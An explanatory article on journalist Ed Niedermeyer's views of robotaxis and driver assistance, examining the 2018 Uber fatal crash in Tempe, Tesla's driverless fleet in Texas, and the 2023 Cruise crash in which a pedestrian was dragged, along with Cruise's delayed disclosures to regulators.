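# Ed Niedermeyer on Uber, Cruise, Waymo and the robotaxi industry

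## Niedermeyer and the line between driverless cars and driver assistance

Edward Niedermeyer is an American journalist who covers the car industry and the companies trying to automate driving. He began blogging about cars in 2008, according to the FreightWaves speaker profile *Ed Niedermeyer*, and later became editor-in-chief of The Truth About Cars, an industry blog, and then a senior editor at The Drive, an online car magazine. His critical book on Tesla, *Ludicrous: The Unvarnished Story of Tesla Motors*, came out in 2019. He also founded The Autonocast, a weekly podcast on autonomous vehicles, which he hosts with the writer Alex Roy and the journalist Kirsten Korosec. Much of his commentary is about robotaxis, for-hire passenger cars that their developers intend to run without a human driver. Uber, Cruise and Waymo have all tried to build them.

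He has also worked for the industry he covers. Another speaker profile, FAV Summit's *Ed Niedermeyer*, describes him as communications director of Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition that promotes public understanding of automated vehicles, and places the job after his years as a reporter. Neither profile dates the job, but FAV Summit puts the coalition's membership at more than 60, and the group's first report, PAVE (2020), counts 61 members in September 2020. The driverless-vehicle developers Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and Aurora had seats on its board, as did the National Safety Council and the National Federation of the Blind, but Tesla did not. Apart from money carried over from its former parent, the only income in the report is members' dues, about $156,000 in the months after March 2020. Tesla's rivals therefore helped to fund his employer, which is a reason for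 some caution when Niedermeyer praises Waymo or faults Tesla. The job does not explain where his views came from, however, because he was already making his central argument at The Drive in March 2019. *How PAVE Can Make A Difference in Autonomous Car Education* (Niedermeyer, 2019), which he wrote as a journalist that January, cited Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" option as proof of how hard the coalition's work would be.

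### One trip in two kinds of car

Engineers rate automated driving on a scale from 0 to 5 maintained by SAE International, a standards body. Farrah distinguished the most important levels in 2025 testimony to Congress for the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association. A Level 2 system requires human supervision at all times, while a Level 3 system requires a human only in specific situations. At Level 4, called high automation, the car in practice drives itself completely, but only within a restricted area. "Driver assistance" covers Level 2 and below. "Driverless operation" means driving on public roads with no human in the car who is expected to supervise or take over. The services discussed here operate at Level 4.

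Suppose a woman is crossing town at dusk in a car with driver assistance. She sits behind the wheel while the system steers, brakes and accelerates. A boy on a bicycle comes out from behind a parked van. If the system doesn't detect him, she has a second or two to notice that the car isn't slowing, decide what to do and do it. If the car hits him, she is the first person to answer for it, as the driver. The boy's family may also sue the manufacturer, but that comes later and takes years. Tesla settled one such suit in 2024, over a crash in 2018.

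If she were riding in the back of a driverless car when the same boy appeared, detecting him would be entirely the system's job. She would have no duty to watch and no pedal to press, and the company running the service would be responsible for a crash. If a fire engine blocked the street further on, the car could use remote assistance, in which staff outside the car view the scene and advise on a way round it. This works because the car can stop and wait. It would not have helped with the bicycle, because there was no time for advice.

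A driverless car accepts a trip only within its operational design domain, the places, roads, speeds and weather in which its developer designed it to drive. A passenger whose destination lies outside that domain will need another way to get there. A consumer driver-assistance system may impose no such limit. According to Niedermeyer, federal crash investigators criticised Tesla after three deaths between 2016 and 2018 because owners could switch on Autopilot, its basic driver-assistance system, on roads for which Tesla had not designed it.

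To move from driver assistance to a driverless car, a developer normally uses a safety driver, a trained employee who sits in the test vehicle and must take over when the automation fails. The developer then validates the system, using tests and other evidence to show that it is safe enough to run without that person. An Autonocast episode excerpted in Car Curious' *Lucid Gravity Review, Nuro, Waymo, Tesla FSD, AV Policy Roundup* covered Nuro during this transition, when it had just received a permit for driverless testing but still had a human operator behind the wheel.

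In a Better Offline interview, *Enron Musk Ft. Ed Niedermeyer* (May 2024), Niedermeyer argued that a vehicle becomes self-driving when its manufacturer or operator takes legal liability for it. This usually gives the same answer as the SAE scale, which is based on who has to supervise, but his test is harder to blur with a product name.

### The argument about supervision

The Drive's *10 Lessons From Uber's Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash* sets out Niedermeyer's case. It appeared on the first anniversary of the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Lesson 3 is that humans are bad at overseeing imperfect automation. Most driving is boring, and a system that handles nearly all of it leaves the supervisor with nothing to do for long stretches, so their attention drifts.

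By 2024 Niedermeyer was describing supervising a driver-assistance system as a vigilance task, the psychologists' term for watching a mostly uneventful scene and reacting fast to a rare signal. He told Better Offline that research on the problem goes back about a century, and gave the radar operators of the Second World War as an example. He thinks people are decent drivers but much worse at vigilance tasks. Improving the system can make things worse for a while, because supervisors stay alert when it fails every few minutes but learn to stop looking when it fails only every few weeks.

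Developers can reduce the problem by selecting and training safety drivers, putting two in each car, limiting their hours and checking on them. In 2019 Niedermeyer thought the problem was limited in test fleets because companies had begun taking these steps. A company that sells the same kind of automation to the public has far less control over who sits behind the wheel. Tesla was then preparing to give "Full Self-Driving" to some customers before validating it, and he wrote that this would turn them into "untrained and unsupervised safety drivers".

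In the 2024 interview, Niedermeyer takes this further by asking who benefits. He borrows the phrase "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish to describe a human who absorbs the blame for a machine's mistake, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact. He argues that Tesla's customers have little chance of catching the system's errors, and that this hardly matters to the company because the customer is there to carry the liability.

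Niedermeyer does not object to driver assistance as such. He praised automatic emergency braking, which he credited with cutting frontal crashes by something like 40 percent. He said it works because nobody relies on it; the human drives, and the system catches the occasional lapse. A Level 2 system steers and brakes for miles on end, leaving the person to catch its mistakes. Koopman (2023), an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, made the same distinction in testimony to Congress, where he called partial automation a convenience feature that "does not contribute to safety" and attributed the documented gains to other technology.

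PAVE takes almost the same position in an undated statement on road testing and naming. It says that using untrained consumers to validate beta-level software on public roads is dangerous and departs from the industry's own norms. It adds that systems needing human oversight "are not self-driving and should not be called self-driving". The statement is so close to Niedermeyer's view that it should not count as independent support, given his job at PAVE and the companies on its board. It does show that his view was common among developers of driverless cars, and that they had a commercial reason to want the term "self-driving" kept for their own product.

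### How well drivers supervise

A federal investigation gives the most direct support for the first step of the argument. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, reported in April 2024 on Tesla crashes from January 2018 to August 2023. According to Better Offline's summary, Tesla's driver-assistance systems contributed to at least 467 collisions and 13 deaths. The summary also described a pattern of avoidable crashes involving hazards that an attentive driver would have seen, which is the pattern a failure of vigilance would produce. These findings cover older software, and Tesla has since changed both the software and its warnings to inattentive drivers.

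Newer figures are harder to interpret. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter by a critic of the company, counted 950 crashes with deployed airbags among Teslas using driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026. City crashes had risen 186 percent in a year and highway crashes 160 percent. More driving and a shift towards city streets explain part of the rise, but Motorhead calculates that crashes grew faster than miles driven. Tesla says that cars using its system have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Neither source separates crashes caused by an inattentive driver from those in which the software left no time to react or somebody else ran a red light.

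Tesla's own employees have also struggled to supervise its cars. DSHR's Blog's *More On Robotaxis* (2026) collects figures for the company's taxi service in Austin, Texas, between July and November 2025, when every car had a safety monitor in the front passenger seat who could intervene. The cars had nine reported crashes in roughly 500,000 miles, or about one every 55,000 miles. Human drivers have an estimated one every 200,000 miles, including unreported collisions. Nine is a small number and some of the crashes were minor, but the service still crashed more often than human drivers do, even with a paid monitor who had no other task.

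Raffi Krikorian, who once headed Uber's self-driving unit, has described in The Atlantic his own crash in a Tesla. One crash cannot establish a crash rate, but his is of interest because he was an informed buyer who had run a programme that depended on people supervising automation.

Driver-assistance systems keep getting better, and Roy, Niedermeyer's co-host, reports crossing the country hands-off. But safety depends on how often the system makes a dangerous error multiplied by how often the driver fails to catch it. As a hypothetical example, if a system makes one such error every 1,000 miles and its driver catches 99 percent of them, one goes uncaught every 100,000 miles. If the system becomes ten times better but the driver, now bored, catches only 80 percent, one goes uncaught every 50,000 miles, so the better system is more dangerous. If the driver still catches 95 percent, the figure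 is one every 200,000 miles, and the improvement has made driving safer. Niedermeyer's argument therefore requires attention to decline faster than the software improves. He gives a good reason to expect a decline but doesn't measure its speed.

Roy's coast-to-coast trip cannot settle that either. It was about 3,000 miles, and a faultless run of that length is statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as one in 1,000 miles. The trip does show how far the technology has come since 2019 and why a driver might stop watching.

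### Tesla's cars with nobody inside

A stronger challenge comes from Texas, where Tesla has removed the human monitor from the car. In March 2026, Electrek's *Tesla expands unsupervised ‘Robotaxi’ area in Austin* (2026) put the number of cars running without a monitor at between four and eight. When Texas began requiring registration in late May, Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reported 42 Teslas and 577 Waymos. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) reported that the state's register listed 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos after an update on 17 November. Just over half of the Teslas were Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026) put the number of Cybercabs alone at 1,107 by the end of the month, which would bring Tesla's total to about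 1,840 if the number of its other cars held steady.

A registered car is not necessarily carrying passengers, and riders had logged only 518 of those Cybercabs. The main alternative source is Robotaxi Tracker, a site that relies largely on riders' logs. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, cites its count of more than 1,300 cars across all of Tesla's cities in early December. *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*, in The Next Web, notes that the site's compiler interned on Tesla's robotaxi team for a summer and that the tracker records what observers happen to see.

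Tesla's mileage figures need the same care. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reported that milestone at the start of September. Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, which covers the period to 18 October, gives 608,130 miles without a monitor in Dallas alone. An automated news summary, DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), puts the report's total at 4.99 million kilometres, or about 3.1 million miles, in seven cities. It says there were no injuries, whereas human drivers would have caused an estimated nine injury crashes. On 2 December Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari points out that the company did not say whether that figure includes supervised driving.

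If the injury comparison holds up, it is the best evidence Tesla has produced, although the company made the comparison itself. The crash reports so far do not contradict it. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers the Cybercab's first two months in service, and Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* breaks down the eight crashes. Four happened in driverless service, at about five miles an hour or less. The two with reported injuries happened during tests at higher speeds with a driver aboard.

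A car with nobody in the driver's seat may still be supervised remotely. In March, Electrek found that Tesla was still supervising its cars this way, and Motorhead cites five interventions by remote operators as grounds for doubting that the cars are really at Level 4. The definition of remote assistance matters here because staff who advise a stopped car leave the driving to the system, while staff who watch a moving car and step in are doing a safety driver's job. Lesson 3 applies to them as much as to a safety driver in the car.

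Niedermeyer was right in 2024 that driverless service would arrive in limited areas before it reached private cars, but he was too confident that cheap sensors ruled it out. He said then that nothing Tesla was doing counted as self-driving and that Waymo was the only company really doing it. He compared Waymo's method to turning the street into a board game. A computer can beat people at chess because the game is bounded and every piece is visible. Waymo bounds its problem by driving only in chosen areas, and it uses an expensive set of sensors to see what is around the car. He thought both conditions were incompatible with a car that people buy, which has to be affordable and go anywhere. Tesla's taxis run inside mapped service areas, but without the expensive sensors. People who own Teslas still have to supervise a product now named Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

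### Waymo's case against building up from driver assistance

Waymo disputes that last point. In a talk to start-up founders, quoted by DSHR's Blog in August 2026, its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, conceded that people drive using only their eyes, and that cameras alone are therefore "a very reasonable way to go" for a company that wants roughly human performance or an assistance product. For full autonomy that is much safer than a human, he said, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". More data and better software help for a time, but they can't make up for information the sensors never captured.

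Niedermeyer gave the example of a dust storm in Phoenix, where the camera showed almost nothing but lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detected a pedestrian at the roadside. Radar works through fog and rain and measures speed directly. Waymo combines all three in a single model of the scene, so each sensor does more than back up the others. By this reasoning, steady improvement will not turn driver assistance into full autonomy, because the choice of sensors that makes it cheap enough to sell also limits how good it can become.

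Dolgov is describing a competitor's product, and he doesn't say how safe camera-only driving will be when its progress levels off. If it ends up somewhat safer than human drivers, Tesla has a workable taxi service and Waymo has a safer one. If it ends up less safe, Tesla has removed the human driver too soon. Tesla's record is still too short to show how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. American drivers cover around 80 million miles for each road death, eight times the largest mileage total that Tesla has claimed.

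## Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, 2018

Uber set up its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), in Pittsburgh in 2015. By early 2018 the unit employed more than 1,000 people and kept 40 test cars, all modified Volvo XC90s, in Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix. On the night of Sunday 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue. She was the first pedestrian killed by an automated test car.

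The fullest account of the crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is an independent federal agency that determines the probable causes of transport accidents but does not assign blame or legal liability. It adopted the report eight months after Niedermeyer published his ten lessons from the crash, so the findings are a good test of those lessons.

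### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The road was dry and lit, and the speed limit was 45 mph. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. The system recorded how it classified Herzberg as the car approached her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
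| 5.6 | Vehicle | First detection, by radar, about 350 feet ahead; no predicted path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary or moving along the next lane, by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer round it |
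| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking held back for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez turns the wheel; the car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The radar and lidar detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop, but the software failed to predict her path. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class, so it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along it. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded her past positions and treated her as a new object. Uber's engineers had also not included crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted from her movement that she would cross if it had consistently classified her as a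 pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but the system did not alert her when it began. Afterwards it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to soften the impact. The delay probably mattered less than the four seconds before it. Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up, and a rough calculation from the board's figures suggests that braking immediately within that limit would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to perhaps 30 or 35.

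The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking with pedestrian detection, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, re-enacted the crash on a closed course and found that a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

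Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The board estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond in time. Vasquez said she had been using the car's control tablet, but the tablet's records showed no activity.

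### Uber's culture and Robbie Miller's warning

In The Drive, Niedermeyer described the crash as a cascade of failures and blamed much of it on Uber's culture. He thought the company rushed, avoided oversight and managed appearances, and he traced those habits to its former chief executive, Travis Kalanick. He drew part of his evidence from a lawsuit in which Waymo accused one of its former engineers of taking lidar technology to Uber.

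The board faulted the same culture but based its finding on how ATG ran its tests. The unit had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was responsible for managing safety but had no experience in it. A camera faced each safety driver, yet supervisors rarely looked at the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's before the crash. ATG had reason to check, because in the eleven months to February 2018 it had caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone policy and had dismissed nine of them.

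The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed three contributing factors: ATG's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of safety drivers and lack of measures against complacency. It attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". It also agreed with Niedermeyer's third lesson, that people are bad at supervising automation.

Robbie Miller, an Uber manager who worked in ATG's testing operations, had made many of the same criticisms before the crash. On 13 March, five days before Herzberg died, he emailed the head of the unit and six other executives and lawyers to warn that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". The Information later published the email. Miller wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February and that the cars shouldn't be "hitting things every 15,000 miles", as Fortune (2018) also reported.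 According to Smart Cities Dive, he also wrote that safety drivers had to take over every one to three miles and complained that Uber had been slow to investigate incidents, including one in which a car drove along the sidewalk.

Miller's 15,000-mile figure is hard to reconcile with the board's count. ATG's records listed 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, apart from the fatal one. Another vehicle hit Uber's in 33 of them, and Uber's car did the hitting in only two. Miller's account implies about 14 damaged cars in February alone. He blamed the operators as well as the technology, so he was probably also counting damage done while people were driving. His figure is better evidence of how carelessly Uber ran its fleet than of how often its software caused a collision.

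Niedermeyer thought the email showed "just how preventable" the death was. Five days was little time to reform a test programme, and the email alone does not prove that executives ignored it. But Miller's proposals were practical. He wanted more than one person in each car, reviews of every crash, an end to driving miles for their own sake and a way for employees to ground the fleet. When ATG resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and let any employee request a halt on safety grounds. It also installed cameras that alerted the safety driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

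Some of Niedermeyer's details were wrong or remain unsupported. He wrote that safety drivers were undertrained and worked long hours, and that Uber had left one person in a car for ten hours at a time. ATG limited driving time to ten hours, with compulsory breaks, and Vasquez had been driving for about 45 minutes that night. She had completed a three-week course and covered the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The board ruled out fatigue and lack of experience or knowledge as factors. Niedermeyer also placed ATG's headquarters in Phoenix instead of Pittsburgh.

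He also claimed that engineers had removed an emergency braking system to impress Uber's incoming chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, with a smooth ride. The board recorded technical reasons for switching off Volvo's system. The one-second delay in Uber's own software was related to avoiding needless hard braking, which is closer to his account, but the board did not link it to Khosrowshahi.

### Was the race to autonomy the root cause?

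Niedermeyer's first lesson was "This Is Not A Race". He traced nearly all the other failures to the "race to autonomy", the belief that the first company to deploy self-driving cars will take most of the rewards. Companies used this idea to raise money, investors to justify their bets, and journalists to simplify a difficult subject. He argued that although nobody could say where the finish line was, the race rewarded speed and high mileage at the expense of oversight.

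Evidence suggests that Uber was in a hurry. In autumn 2017 it cut its crews from two people to one, and told investigators that this let it run more test cars. Mother Jones' *Uber Really Shouldn’t Be In the Driverless Car Business* (2018) mentions worries that a person working alone would find it harder to stay alert. It also cites a New York Times report that Uber planned to apply for a licence to run a driverless service that December, although a year earlier its cars could not go 13 miles without a problem.

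Waymo and Cruise were in the same race, however, and neither had killed a pedestrian. This is weak evidence that they were more careful than Uber, because the test fleets of the time had driven far less than the distance American drivers cover for each road death. A careless developer could easily have gone years without a fatal crash, so Uber may have been unlucky as well as careless.

The companies' practices are more informative than their death counts. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise used two safety drivers in each test car when Uber had gone down to one. A difference in safety culture can explain why only Uber made that cut, but pressure that both companies faced cannot. Some of Uber's failures also had little to do with haste. Uber could have reviewed footage from the cameras already in its cars without delaying anything. Efrati, in *Infighting, ‘Busywork,’ Missed Warnings*, describes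 a unit that had spent $2.5 billion and was still nowhere near a reliable car, which sounds more like disorganisation than haste.

The race is therefore better seen as a pressure on every developer than as the root cause of this crash. It gave Uber a motive to cut corners, and Uber had no safety department to object. The distinction matters because regulators can't easily stop companies from competing, but they can require a safety plan and a second person in the car.

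### Arizona's light regulation

Niedermeyer's criticism of Arizona was better supported. He argued that the state's governor, Doug Ducey, had courted developers by asking little of them and so had contributed to Herzberg's death. The board also found that the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight" was a contributing factor.

A 2015 executive order let companies test automated cars without applying to the state. A second order, signed 17 days before the crash, required a written statement from companies testing cars with nobody inside, though the department had no process for verifying it. Uber submitted nothing, because companies with a person in the car did not have to. When the board adopted its report in November 2019, Arizona had not changed these rules, and another company could have tested there as Uber had.

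California already required a permit. Pennsylvania published guidance in July 2018, and its officials said the crash had influenced it. For tests above 25 mph, the guidance calls for either a second person in the car or extra training for a driver working alone. Pennsylvania's permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing there had one. The board cautioned that no comprehensive studies had examined whether such state rules improved safety.

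Niedermeyer's account of how Uber came to Arizona wrongly says that California pulled the company's testing permits after its cars ran red lights in San Francisco. Uber was testing there without a permit in September 2016, according to a February 2017 Verge article copied on the site techyes, and a lawyer for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles wrote to tell the company that it needed one. The correction makes Uber look worse, because it had put its cars on the road without the approval California required. By the time of the crash, San Francisco was again one of ATG's five test locations.

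He also said little about the federal government, which the board criticised at length. NHTSA invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require them or publish evaluations. Only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. The board recommended making the assessments compulsory and having NHTSA review them.

Niedermeyer warned other states that "if you forgo regulation, you invite personal injury lawsuits", and pointed to a $10 million suit against Arizona and its governor. He thought lax rules would hurt the industry too. Public trust in automated cars had fallen since the crash, and people had attacked Waymo's cars in Arizona. He argued that developers made the hostility worse when they dismissed people's fears as backward.

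### The street and the sensors

The central reservation where Herzberg crossed had brick paths in the shape of an X. Niedermeyer thought they looked like an unpainted crosswalk and urged cities to check their streets for such features before inviting automated cars. The board agreed that the bricks looked like a pathway, and the city replaced them with rocks after the crash. But signs there directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet away, and the board listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired, but not the design of the paths, among the contributing factors. Her blood contained methamphetamine, which Niedermeyer's article did not mention.

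Uber should still have expected someone to cross there. Streetsblog USA notes that pedestrians had used that stretch before, and ATG's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber trained them for this hazard with dummies that moved into the road, but had left it out of its software.

The evidence gives less support to Niedermeyer's argument about sensors. He wrote that radar and lidar can struggle to identify pedestrians at night, and he was surprised that so few developers had added thermal cameras, which detect body heat. In Tempe the existing sensors did detect Herzberg, and the failure came afterwards. A thermal camera might still have helped the software recognise her as a person, and a consistent classification would have let it track her movement across the road.

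Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. Uber's engineers knew by then exactly what the software had to handle, so the result is weak evidence of how it would cope with other hazards. But it does suggest that better software could have prevented this crash with the sensors already on the car.

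### Who answered for the crash

In 2019 Niedermeyer complained that the law did not make clear who is responsible when an automated car crashes. He accepted that Vasquez bore some responsibility but thought Uber shared it, because it had put her in the car alone and unsupervised. The board's findings support his view that both were responsible, but the criminal case did not divide responsibility that way.

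Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, and never faced a criminal charge. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. Her plea was to an undesignated felony, which could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

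The law journal article asks whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably be expected to respond in an instant. That is a fair question about automated driving in general but a weak defence of Vasquez, who would have had several seconds if she had been watching the road. But Uber had made her the last safeguard. It had removed her colleague, switched off Volvo's automatic braking and designed its own system to rely on her in an emergency without alerting her when one began. Her case partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, which Niedermeyer later applied to Tesla's customers, because she took the criminal blame for a failure she shared with her employer. Unlike the people he had in mind, however, she had a good chance of preventing it.

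### Uber's exit and return

Uber restarted its tests on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. *Uber and Waymo End Their Phoenix Robotaxi Partnership* (Torres, 2026) recounts that Uber sold ATG in 2020. Uber later returned to robotaxis by offering other companies' cars in its app. Riders could hail a Waymo through Uber in Phoenix from 2023, and later in Austin and Atlanta under an exclusive arrangement.

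In August 2026 Khosrowshahi said that Uber expected to commit over $10 billion "over the coming years" to bring automated vehicles to market, according to Yildirim's *‘They’ve Had Their Fair Share of Issues’* (2026). Uber had more than 30 partners. It had robotaxis in seven cities and planned to reach 28 by the end of 2028. Its investors fear that services such as Waymo's will take its ride-hailing customers, so it is again under pressure to keep up. Khosrowshahi still argued for a "more deliberate" pace than the wider AI industry's, close to what Niedermeyer had asked for in 2019.

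Relying on partners also exposes Uber to their mistakes. Car Curious' *Alex Got Solar, Uber’s AV Future, Waymo Ops, Gossip, Ed’s Fave Robotaxis*, an annotated guide to a May 2026 episode of The Autonocast, covers a federal investigation of Avride, which supplies cars to Uber. The investigation followed more than a dozen crashes, one causing a minor injury, and concerned how the cars changed lanes and responded to other vehicles and stationary objects.

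A speaker in the same episode suggested that tension with Waymo would push Uber back towards Kalanick's policy of developing its own system. The tension has since grown. In late June, *Uber is no longer offering Waymo rides in Phoenix* (Washenko, 2026) reported that the partnership there had ended and also suggested that Uber might start to rely on robotaxis of its own. In July, *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (Popa, 2026) reported that Waymo would launch its own app in both cities in January 2028, and *Waymo To End Uber Partnership And Launch Standalone App In 2028* (Ubergizmo, 2026) carried Waymo's confirmation in November. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the experience of riding through Uber a "crapshoot", according to *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (Slashdot, 2026). However, Khosrowshahi said in August that he planned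 to avoid depending on any one partner by working with more of them, which is quite different from building a self-driving system in-house.

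## Cruise's pedestrian-dragging crash and suspension, 2023

By 2023 Cruise was much further along than Uber had ever been. General Motors (GM) bought the San Francisco company in 2016. Cruise began giving driverless rides in the city in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. Its cars also blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. In August 2023, after one of them collided with a fire engine, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses automated cars, asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

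On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then drove on with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise also mishandled what it told reporters and regulators about the crash.

### From the green light to the final stop

Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. The robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her own signal. She took 2.6 seconds to cross the robotaxi's lane. The software predicted that she would be out of the way before the car arrived, so the car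 accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in front of it. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

Oncoming traffic then forced her to stop in the Nissan's lane. The robotaxi's software was tracking her and the Nissan and predicted paths for them that could cross, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph. Within a second the software lost track of her, and after that it detected her only intermittently.

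She entered the robotaxi's lane 21.5 feet ahead of the car, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The car would have missed her if it had braked at once, but the software took another half second to send the command, and the car hit her at almost 19 mph. Few people could have reacted in that time either. Koopman's stronger point is that the danger was visible earlier, when she was stranded in the next lane and then struck there. That was reason enough to slow down, and at least some human drivers would have done so.

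The car's next move is much harder to defend. It stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then pulled away. Its software had misread the collision as a side impact and was trying to pull over to a stable stop out of traffic. The car reached 7.7 mph with the woman's legs in view of a side camera. It stopped only because a wheel was slipping against her body, which the software registered as a fault. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Even Exponent, which Cruise was paying, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

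Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected within five seconds and could see and hear what was happening, but the car was already moving. Cruise had not designed it to wait for their advice. Koopman suggests this was because complaints about stalled robotaxis blocking the streets gave Cruise an incentive to clear the lane quickly. A person in the car could have prevented the dragging, and Koopman thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too soon, for business and publicity reasons. Niedermeyer had called this kind of pressure the race to autonomy.

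### What Cruise disclosed, and when

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors for its report, which Cruise (2024) published that January. The first news stories blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, and Cruise's executives spent the night trying to correct them. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any employee knew about the dragging that evening, although a contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood.

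At 3:45 a.m. Matthew Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues online that the car had moved forward after the collision, apparently with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew by the time the company began briefing officials later that morning.

| Date | Audience | What Cruise provided | The dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October | Reporters | Video ending at the impact, and a statement that the car stopped at once | Left out |
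| 3 October, 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Video that kept freezing | Not mentioned; Cruise sent the full video at 1:40 p.m. |
| 3 October, 11:30 a.m. | DMV and highway patrol | Disputed | Not mentioned |
| 3 October, afternoon | San Francisco transport, police and fire officials | Full video, with no faults | Discussed |
| 3 October and about a week later | NHTSA | First two written reports | Left out |
| 13 October | DMV | Copy of the full video | Visible |
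| Early November | NHTSA | Third written report | Included, after GM pressed for it |

Cruise's senior leaders discussed the dragging of the pedestrian at 6:45 a.m. and decided not to amend the company's public statement. Staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". Outlets including CNBC and ABC News published versions of this claim. The head of communications argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Two days later, a Forbes reporter asked whether the car had dragged the woman. Cruise didn't respond, and Forbes broke the story on 6 October.

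The DMV meeting is harder to judge. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video DMV officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and they learned of the second movement from another agency. Several Cruise employees recalled Wood playing the full 45-second video, with connection problems, but another employee's account matched the DMV's. A forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Both accounts could be true if the video froze at the crucial moment, as it had for NHTSA an hour earlier.

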